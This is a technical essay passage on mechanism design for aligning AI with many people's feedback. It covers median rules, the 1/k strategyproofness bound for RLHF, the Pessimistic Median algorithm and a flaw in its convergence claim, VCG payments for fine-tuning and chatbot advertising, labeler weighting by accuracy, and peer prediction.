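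A high β also discourages teaching. When the robot had only one person to serve, the person with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 to teach it and gained 4.1 from its later work. If β were above 205, the lost 0.02 would outweigh the gain, so the person would make two staples and the robot would follow with 90 more. The person had no reason to lie in that example, so the high β would only make the robot less well informed. A high β makes people behave as experts working alone. This makes the old assumption of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) true, but it gives up the advantage that assistance games were meant to have over IRL.

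In the model, a demonstration is costly only when it departs from what the person giving it enjoys. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would not have gone wrong if it had learned from people's work accounts, where sending profanity has consequences. That may be right, but those consequences depend on what a message says, not on whether it is sincere. They would deter someone who really wanted an offensive chatbot as well as someone who was exaggerating. They would also put pressure on people with honest but unpopular opinions, who might misreport to stay out of trouble.

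The approach is most convincing when people repeatedly do something for their own benefit and care little about how the machine uses it. A taxi driver who took bad routes to influence a navigation system would lose time on every trip and might never affect the system. Someone who plays songs they dislike to influence a shared playlist has to listen to them. But a thumbs-up takes only a second, and giving a false one has almost no downside for the user. Similarly, a labeler who picks the worse of two chatbot answers usually has no use for either, so β is close to zero, and any incentive to be honest has to come from how the machine combines labelers' choices or from what the labeler is paid.

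## Median rules and the welfare cost of honest reporting

Even when a false report carries no penalty, a machine can encourage honesty by combining people's reports in the right way. The simplest case is the choice of a single number. Suppose Ben wants the robot to spend 0.2 of its time in the garden, Ann wants 0.6 and Cal wants 0.7, and each is less happy the further the robot's share is from their ideal. These preferences are *single-peaked*, which means that the options lie along a line and each person has one best point, with options getting worse in both directions.

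If the robot uses the mean of the three reports, honest reporting gives 0.5. Cal can claim 1.0, which raises the mean to 0.6, closer to what he wants. The median, or middle report, is 0.6, and Cal cannot raise it because any claim above 0.6 leaves Ann's report in the middle. He could only lower it by claiming less than 0.6. Ben could only raise it, which he doesn't want, and Ann already has her ideal. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy for all three. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people may hold any ranking. Single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings, such as those that place both 0 and 1 above 0.5.

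*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses a general test for strategyproofness that goes back to Barberà and Peleg (1990). Other people's reports determine the menu of outcomes that a person can bring about. A procedure is strategyproof if an honest report always selects that person's favourite from the menu. Under the median, Cal's menu runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and his honest report selects his favourite, 0.6. Under the mean, his menu runs from about 0.27 to 0.6, but his honest report selects 0.5 even though he prefers 0.6.

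The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a rule that uses only people's ideal points and treats everyone alike is strategyproof only if it takes a median, possibly after adding fixed artificial votes, or *phantoms*. Phantoms can bring the result closer to the mean. If three people report 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 1/3. With phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, the median of the five numbers is 1/3.

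### More than one dimension

Medians are less reliable when the machine has to choose several things at once. Suppose Ann wants the robot to spend all its time in the garden, Ben wants it always in the workshop and Cal wants it always in the kitchen. The median share for each job is 0, so the robot does nothing. Strategyproof rules for dividing a budget exist, but they have to move the phantoms until the medians add up to the whole budget. They also assume that people judge a division by the sum of its differences from their ideal.

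A machine that learns from comparisons has another problem, because it takes medians of people's weights rather than of the outcomes they want, and then looks for the best available option. Suppose a chatbot can again give only answer *a*, with half a unit each of humour and detail, or answer *b*, with three quarters of a unit of humour and no detail.

| | Weight on humour | Weight on detail | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
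|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Median weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

If everyone is honest, the chatbot gives answer *a*. If Ann claims not to care about detail, the median weight on detail falls to 0 and the chatbot gives answer *b*. Ann gains 0.1, but total welfare falls from 1.55 to 1.35. She does like detail, but here she can get more humour only by giving up detail.

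### The 1/k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data.

The proof translates an election into a learning problem. Each candidate becomes an action the machine could take, and each action has its own feature, so a labeler's weights are the values of the actions. A voter's ranking becomes a set of weights, with 1 for the favourite, slightly less than 1 for the second choice, and almost nothing for the rest, in descending order. A learning method uses these weights to pick an action, and the matching candidate wins. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule, which must therefore have a dictator or only two possible winners unless it uses chance.

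Dictatorships and rules with only two possible winners both serve some groups badly. Suppose there are ten labelers and Ann is the dictator, so her favourite wins. The other nine rank her favourite last and her second choice first. Her favourite is worth 1 to the group in total, while her second choice is worth almost 10. A rule with two possible winners does even worse when everyone considers both nearly worthless.

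To cover methods that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a group like the one in Dutta and colleagues' example, where everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice. A lottery over pairs of options could pick it, so the proof includes many options that might be the shared second choice. With 1,000 of them, at least one has no more than a 0.2% chance of winning such a lottery, and the proof makes that one the shared second choice.

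This part of the proof has a gap. Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance covers rules that are strategyproof for every voter with a given ranking, however strong their preferences, but the construction gives each ranking only one set of values. Hylland's theorem closes the gap for rules that always choose an option that everyone likes best, because those rules must be random dictatorships.

If no option has negative value for anyone, random dictatorship achieves the 1/*k* guarantee. Each person has a 1/*k* chance of getting their favourite option, which they value at least as much as the best option for the group. The expected total across everyone is therefore at least 1/*k* of the best total. A fixed dictator offers no such guarantee, because that person might hardly care about the outcome while everyone else cares a great deal.

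### The Pessimistic Median algorithm

The 1/*k* bound depends on people being able to value each option independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore restrict the options and propose a four-step algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's comparisons separately, to find the weights that make that person's answers most probable.
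2. Build a *confidence set* around each estimate, containing all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the answers. The set is narrow where the comparisons are informative and wide where they are not.
3. Choose one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, find the lowest reward it could earn under any of these medians. Choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

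Suppose the only feature is detail, which the machine can set anywhere from −1 to 1. The estimated weights are 0.5 for Ann, −0.4 for Ben and 0.3 for Cal, and each could be off by up to 0.2. The median could then be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Since the median must be positive, the machine sets detail to 1.

If Cal's estimate were 0.1 instead, the median could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. Either more or less detail might be harmful, so the cautious choice is 0. If 0.1 is Cal's true weight, he would gain 0.1 by answering as though it were 0.3. Lying helps him only because his real preference is too weak for the data to show its direction, so the possible gain shrinks as the confidence sets shrink.

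The first guarantee limits what labeler *i* can gain by lying, whatever the other labelers report:

gain ≤ c × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler, *c* is a constant, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly labeler *i*'s comparisons cover the policies the machine could choose. It accounts for every policy because a lie might lead the machine to any of them. Labelers cannot change κᵢ because they do not choose what to compare. Halving the bound requires about four times as many comparisons from each labeler.

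The second guarantee limits how far average welfare falls short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ c × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The factor κ* measures how poorly the data from the labeler with the worst coverage cover the best policy. The first term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second term comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labelers. With 100 labelers instead of 10, each would have to provide about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

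That requirement is probably stricter than necessary. The proof adds up the errors of all the labelers, but the median in any one feature cannot move by more than the largest single error. A sharper proof could probably remove the factor *k*, though it would have to assume good data on every feature.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the welfare bound also holds if labelers use dominant strategies that are not fully honest. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign. They also extend both guarantees to tasks with several steps, where labelers compare whole trajectories.

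### Why independent features restore honesty

Both guarantees assume that the machine can choose the average amount of each feature independently, anywhere within fixed limits. The possible combinations then form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with one dimension for each feature. Answers *a* and *b* do not form a box. If the chatbot could choose any amount of humour up to three quarters of a unit and any amount of detail up to half a unit, it would provide the maximum of both, since both median weights are positive. Ann would get 0.9, more than either answer gave her, and she would have no reason to hide that she likes detail.

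Suppose the feasible set is a box, so each feature can be set independently between a lower and an upper limit. The machine then sets a feature to its upper limit if the median weight on it is positive and to its lower limit if the median is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature between more and less, and majority voting between two options is strategyproof. Reporting a weight of 10 has the same effect as reporting 0.1. Honest reporting would be a dominant strategy if the reported weights were measured without error, and only estimation error weakens this guarantee to near-honesty.

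The assumption is strong because it rules out trade-offs between features. A chatbot cannot be both brief and exhaustive, a driverless car may have to choose between its passengers and pedestrians, and a robot cannot be in the garden and the kitchen at once. The algorithm still handles disagreement about whether a feature is good or bad, but its guarantees do not cover cases where people agree that several features are good and disagree about which to give up.

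*Algorithmic Impact* (2026) avoids this limitation by having people vote on queries instead of features. A query is a choice between two outputs, and the system uses each person's reported weights to infer which they would choose. It can decide each query separately even when the outputs mix several features. The paper proves that this method is strategyproof as long as extra support for an output never makes the system less likely to choose it. A designer could therefore use majority voting, require a two-thirds majority, or choose each output with a probability equal to its share of the vote.

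Choosing in proportion to votes gives everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship. The paper also shows that a single model can reproduce this result, or come as close to it as the designer likes, by randomizing its answers. But the method works only if each query has two possible answers. If a query has three and preferences among them are unrestricted, the original theorem applies again.

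### Whether more labelers bring welfare closer to the optimum

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their algorithm converges to the best policy as the numbers of labelers and comparisons increase. This is true only if the median weight approaches the mean weight, which is not guaranteed.

Suppose the machine can set a feature anywhere from −1 to 1. For 51% of people the weight on this feature is −0.1, and for the other 49% it is +1. The mean weight is 0.439, so the best policy sets the feature to 1 and gives an average welfare of 0.439. The median weight is −0.1, so the algorithm sets the feature to −1 and average welfare is −0.439. Adding labelers makes this mistake more likely. People with weight −0.1 are the majority about 58% of the time in a random sample of 101 people, and about 98% of the time in a sample of 10,001.

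The proof relies on a false lemma, which states that the median of a large sample must be close to the mean because very large deviations from the mean are rare. Their rarity limits the distance between the median and the mean but does not reduce it to zero. In the example, 51% of people are 0.539 below the mean, so the median is also 0.539 below it. The median of any population is within one standard deviation of its mean, and the standard deviation here is about 0.55, so the example is close to the worst case.

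The conclusion would be correct if the weights had a symmetric distribution, because the median and the mean would then coincide. The version of the paper posted in March 2025 does not assume symmetry, and it contains no experiments. It restricts the weights to a ball of limited radius but does not specify how they are distributed within it. A uniform distribution would be symmetric around zero, so the average weight would approach zero as the group grew, and the best policy would be hardly better than any other. In the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the claim of convergence, subject to assumptions about how well the data cover the possible policies, but mention neither symmetry nor experiments. Better coverage would not help in the 51% example, because the algorithm makes the wrong choice even when given everyone's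 exact weights.

The algorithm does not need full symmetry, however. With exact weights and independent features, it chooses the best policy whenever the median and mean weights have the same sign for every feature. If 60% of people had a weight of 0.1 and 40% had a weight of 1, the distribution would be skewed, but the algorithm would still make the right choice because the median (0.1) and the mean (0.46) are both positive.

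Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) studied how to estimate a population's mean when the people who supply the numbers each want the estimate to be close to their own number. For symmetric distributions, they found strategyproof estimators that are more accurate than the median. They also identified the strategyproof estimators with the best worst-case accuracy.

A better estimator of this kind would not fix the Pessimistic Median algorithm, because the algorithm acts only on the sign of the result. If the phantoms were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the majority would still decide the outcome. If they were all positive, the 49% would win, even if their weight were only +0.1 and the majority's were −1.

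No strategyproof procedure without payments or costly reports can do well in both populations. Everyone with a positive weight wants as much of the feature as possible, whether the weight is 0.1 or 1, so the procedure must treat them alike. The same goes for everyone with a negative weight. If the same people make up the 51% in both populations, the procedure must choose the same average level of the feature in both. Any level that raises welfare in one lowers it in the other, so the highest welfare the procedure can guarantee is zero, which a coin flip also achieves.

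| Weights in the population | Best possible welfare | Median | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% at −0.1, 49% at +1 | 0.439 | −0.439 | −0.009 |
| 51% at −1, 49% at +0.1 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.009 |
| 60% at +1, 40% at −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

When people feel equally strongly, the median gives the best result and random dictatorship wastes most of the possible welfare. When a majority with mild preferences faces a minority with strong ones, random dictatorship does much less harm than the median, though it still produces no welfare gain. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when outcomes can harm people, and its worst case also involves a majority with mild preferences and a minority with strong ones.

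One way to protect the minority is to maximise total welfare subject to a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. *Algorithmic Impact* tested this on comparisons of language model answers by 2,387 people. Maximising total welfare without a floor left some of them worse off than choosing at random would have, and so did random dictatorship. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate, because it depends on how badly they say an outcome would hurt them. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off person, is a special case of this method, and Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that labelers can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under it.

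*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) accepts some manipulation and limits how much a group can gain from it. The method aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size. The paper assumes that each group cares only about how likely the machine is to choose its favourite output. Under this assumption, groups always report their favourite honestly but may lie about the rest of their ranking, and the paper bounds what they can gain from these lies when every group is strategic. The assumption also gives compromises no value, so a clean kitchen would count as worthless to both Ann, whose favourite job is the garden, and Ben, whose favourite is the workshop.

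The welfare loss may be smaller in real populations than in the worst cases. *Algorithmic Impact* fitted weights to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, driverless car accidents and language model answers, and in all four datasets random dictatorship lost a limited share of the best achievable welfare. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed more about how much features mattered than about whether they were good or bad, which should also help a median rule. However, the paper did not test the Pessimistic Median algorithm, and its estimates of how strongly people feel assume that people answered honestly.

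## Payments and earned influence as incentives for honest feedback

A median rule gives mild and strong preferences the same weight. Charging people for influence can separate the two, since someone who cares little about an outcome will not pay much to get it.

### Paying for the loss one causes

The standard scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. The machine chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each person pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes everyone else.

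Ann values the garden, kitchen and workshop at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. If both are honest, the robot cleans the kitchen. Without Ann, it would have worked in the workshop, which Ben values 0.2 more than the kitchen, so Ann pays 0.2. Ben pays 0.2 for the same reason. If Ann exaggerates and the robot does the garden instead, Ben gets 0 rather than 0.6, so she pays 0.6.

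| Ann claims | Robot does | Ann's reward | Ann pays | Ann's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) (true) | Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Garden | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Honesty is Ann's best choice whatever Ben reports. Her net gain equals her own reward plus Ben's reported reward, minus the most that Ben could have had without her. She cannot affect the amount subtracted, so she wants the robot to maximise the sum of her true values and Ben's reported ones, which it does if she tells the truth. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when people might rank the outcomes in any order. Here outcomes include payments, and everyone is assumed to prefer paying less, which excludes many of those rankings.

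The VCG rule also works for the population on which the median failed, where 51 of 100 people have a weight of −0.1 on a feature and the other 49 have +1. The total weight is 43.9, so the machine sets the feature to its upper limit, 1, which is best for the group. Removing any one person would not change this choice, so nobody pays anything.

But groups can still cheat. If the 51 all claim a weight of −1, the total becomes −2 and the machine sets the feature to its lower limit, −1. Removing any one of them still leaves a negative total, so again nobody pays. Each of the 51 gains 0.2, and each of the other 49 loses 2.

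### What the rule requires

The calculation subtracts payments from rewards, so both must be on the same scale. In practice that scale is money, so the machine maximises what people are willing to pay. In the Pell Grants example, the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and takes one point from each of the other 80%, so including it raises average welfare. But suppose the students who need it are poorer and can afford only 30 cents per point, while the others would pay $1. The information is then worth +$3 to each student who needs it and −$1 to each of the others, for an average of −20 cents. The chatbot leaves it out, even though everyone reported honestly, because the students with the most at stake have the least money.

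It also matters who receives the payments. Ann and Ben get a total reward of 0.8 from a clean kitchen and pay 0.4 in total. If nobody benefits from the payments, each is left with 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 each would get from a coin flip between their favourites with no payments.

Ann and Ben cannot simply pay each other. If Ann received Ben's payment, she would gain by misreporting her preferences. Claiming (0.69, 0.31, 0) would raise his payment from 0.2 to 0.38, and she would still get a clean kitchen. An outsider could keep the money without creating this problem, but if the outsider were the robot's manufacturer, it would earn more from households that disagreed.

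Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, which is partly why they proposed a median rule instead. Payments are easier to imagine where the parties already exchange money, such as when several organisations share the cost of a model.

### Charging for influence on a trained model

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that buy one fine-tuned language model together, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider then trains a model to maximise total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

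Without charges, nearly every group has a reason to lie. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that values every answer, but some more than others, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report.

Suppose two groups of one member each disagree about a joke and a plain answer. The first values the joke at 1 and the plain answer at 0.5, and the second has the opposite values. The original model gives each answer half the time, and the provider uses the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a weight of 1. The first group then faces this choice:

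| Value it reports for the plain answer | Chance of the joke | Its reward | Its payment | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 50% | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| 0 | 62% | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

The payment is the VCG charge, with the training penalty counted in the other group's welfare. Lying raises the first group's reward by 0.06 and its payment by 0.09.

Sun and colleagues prove that this charge makes it a dominant strategy to report both the reward model and the group's size honestly. For common penalties, any other charge that works must differ from this one by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect, and a provider that never pays groups to take part cannot charge less. If the provider's estimate of each reward model is off by at most ε for any answer, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by misreporting its reward model. The method does not work for objectives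 that are not sums, such as the reward of the worst-off person in MaxMin-RLHF.

Calculating the charges takes a lot of computing power, because the provider has to know what the model would have been like without each group. With ten groups, that means ten more training runs. The provider could instead compare the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the provider owing money to some groups.

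Advertising on chatbots makes the problem harder, since a platform cannot retrain a model for every question. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, consider advertisers who try to influence a chatbot's replies by each reporting a reward function or submitting their own language model. Soumalias and colleagues point out that the VCG rule can stop rewarding honesty when the system only approximates the best outcome. An advertiser might then gain by lying if the lie happens to lead the system to a better approximation.

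Soumalias and colleagues' auction, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of candidate replies and draws one at random. The draw favors replies that the advertisers value highly and that a reference model, which stands in for the user's interests, would be likely to give. Soumalias and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy for advertisers, whatever the set of candidates. Each advertiser's charge equals the VCG charge for a machine that could choose only among those candidates, so with the joke and the plain answer as candidates, it would produce the numbers in the table above. The best-performing version also uses advertisers' descriptions of themselves to generate the candidates, and it relies on those descriptions being easy to check.

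An honest advertiser may still lose by taking part. Soumalias and colleagues show that no strategyproof auction whose replies approach the ideal can rule this out, because some replies may harm an advertiser. Their auction does guarantee that an advertiser can expect not to lose if none of the candidate replies would harm it.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar charge to individual labelers, who report a probability for each possible answer. In their example, one labeler gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6 and all the others give it 0.2. The system takes the lowest probability reported for each answer and rescales these to add up to 1, which gives the first answer 1/3. The lone labeler can raise this to exactly 0.6 by claiming 13/15.

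Park and colleagues prove that a VCG charge makes honest reporting a dominant strategy under a family of such pooling rules. But they assume that labelers want the pooled probabilities to match their own. A labeler who thinks one answer is better may want the model to give it every time, and the proof does not cover that case.

Labelers also expect to receive money, not to pay it. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax them or that a company could use negative payments. A company could offset the charge by paying each labeler a flat fee large enough that nobody owed money. The fee would not depend on the answers, so it would not affect the incentive to be honest, but the company would have to pay for it.

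None of these researchers tested their charges on people who could gain from misreporting. Sun and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and two simulated groups, which cared about harmlessness and humour in one task and about the faithfulness and quality of summaries in the other. Overstating a group's size or polarising its reward model raised its reward, but the charge outweighed the gain in every case. The theory already guaranteed this result, apart from sampling error, because the provider was choosing from a fixed list of models.

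Soumalias and colleagues ran 1,250 simulated auctions, each with two invented advertisers. With 20 candidate replies, MOSAIC's output came close to the estimated ideal and used about as much computation as five ordinary queries. This is good evidence that running such an auction is practical for a platform. Park and colleagues tested their methods for modelling labelers' preferences but not the charge they proposed.

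### Influence earned through accuracy

A developer can also reward labelers with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a system that works in rounds. Labelers report how likely it is that the first of two answers is better, and the system trains on a weighted average of their reports. After releasing the model, it observes which answer customers prefer and multiplies each labeler's weight by

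1 − α × (the labeler's average squared error)

where α is a small number that sets how fast weights change.

Scoring labelers by squared error rewards honesty. A labeler who thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they report 0.7, but 0.3 if they report 1. Hedge, a standard method in online learning, can reward exaggeration because it multiplies each labeler's weight by e^(−η × error). At η = 1, the same labeler would get the highest expected weight by reporting about 0.81.

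Hao and Duan prove that labelers maximise their expected weight by reporting honestly. But a labeler's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which also depends on other people's errors. Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights, Ben reports 1, and α is 0.4. If Ann believes the probability is 0.7, she maximises her expected share in the next round by reporting about 0.67. The distortion is small here and shrinks as α falls.

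The system's total error over T rounds with N labelers exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With five labelers, this bound is 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 per round over 50,000. The guarantee is weak at first, since always reporting 0.5 would give an error of only 0.25 per round. In Hao and Duan's example of weekly rounds, 500 rounds would take more than nine years.

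The system can learn much faster when labelers differ widely in skill. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) simulated five workers. The best worker was never off by more than 0.1, while the others were off by at least 0.45. Over 500 rounds, the best worker's share of the weight rose from 0.2 to more than 0.9. In a version that consults only one worker per round, the best worker's chance of being chosen reached nearly 0.8 after 2,500 rounds.

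The 2026 version covers questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is free. Hao and Duan prove that if the check is wrong at most 5% of the time, a worker's best report is within 0.05 of the honest one. They also show that more accurate newcomers can catch up. The recommended α for five workers and 500 rounds is about 0.053. With that α, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of an established worker's weight should overtake that worker within about 215 rounds if the newcomer's average error is lower by 0.2.

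Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to detect whether radio channels were busy. They used about 500,000 transmissions, with reports from radio users whose sensing quality varied. Over 20 rounds, their method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the alternatives, which included a median rule. The result supports the method for factual questions, where a report can be right or wrong.

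### Accuracy when people want different things

In the 2024 version, labelers are accurate if they correctly predict what customers will prefer. They can do this without sharing the customers' tastes, but a labeler who reports a personal preference loses influence if few customers share it.

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users want to see information about Pell Grants and 80% do not. One labeler always reports 1 for including it and another always reports 0, and both are sincere. Their average errors are 0.8 and 0.2. If α is 0.05, their weights shrink by 4% and 1% per round, so after 100 rounds the labeler who agrees with the majority has about 22 times as much weight as the other. A labeler who reported 0.2 would do better than either, but that report would be a forecast of other people's wishes. The system therefore learns what most users want and, like ordinary pooled comparisons, does not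 measure how badly the minority needs the information.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also object to the assumption that labelers want to influence the system's estimate of people's preferences, arguing that labelers care about what the trained model does. The assumption about influence also explains why Hao and Duan concluded in 2024 that median rules are not truthful, although Moulin had proved that they are when people want the outcome to be close to their ideal. The labelers in the 2024 paper want the system to pick their own report as the median, so they try to guess where the median will fall. In 2026, Hao and Duan accept Moulin's result and object only that a median does not give the most accurate worker full weight.

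Someone who cares about the model's behaviour can build up influence with honest answers and then use it to give a lie more weight. If each round has 20 comparisons and α is 0.05, one false answer reduces a labeler's weight by at most 0.25%. In the last round, a false answer carries no penalty. Over time, the scheme gives more influence both to honest people and to people who are waiting for a question they care about.

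### Paying for honest labels when no answer is right

When nobody can check the answers, a system can judge labelers by how well they agree with each other, but this can reward conformity. Hao and Duan prove that under one common method, which estimates labelers' reliability from their answers alone, labelers can gain by giving the answer they expect most others to give.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, a better way to use agreement. The system uses each labeler's answer to forecast what another labeler will say, then pays the first labeler according to how accurate the forecast is.

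Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good or bad, and each labeler judges it correctly 80% of the time. If Ann thinks it is good, the chance that Ben agrees is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If she thinks it is bad, the chance that Ben thinks it is good is only 32%. The system uses her report to forecast the chance that Ben thinks the answer is good, either 68% or 32%, and pays her $1 minus the squared error of that forecast. If she thinks the answer is good, she earns 78 cents on average by saying so and 65 cents by saying the opposite.

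Honesty is not a dominant strategy here, because Ann's calculation assumes that Ben is honest. If all the labelers agreed to call every answer good, each would earn about 90 cents without reading anything.

Peer prediction also requires that people's own views help them predict other people's. If Ann already knows that 20% of labelers like jokes, her own taste does not change her forecast of Ben's answer, so no payment based on his answer can give her a reason to prefer honesty. The method therefore works better for judgements of quality, where labelers see different evidence about the same thing, than for well-known differences in values.

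Even when the payment works, it does not remove a labeler's stake in the trained model. Honesty earns Ann 13 cents more in the example, so she will still lie if a false answer would make the model worth over 13 cents more to her. The developer could raise the payments, but would first have to know how much labelers care about the model, which they may have reasons to hide. A peer-prediction payment also does not depend on how many users a lie harms, whereas a VCG charge rises with the loss that other people report.
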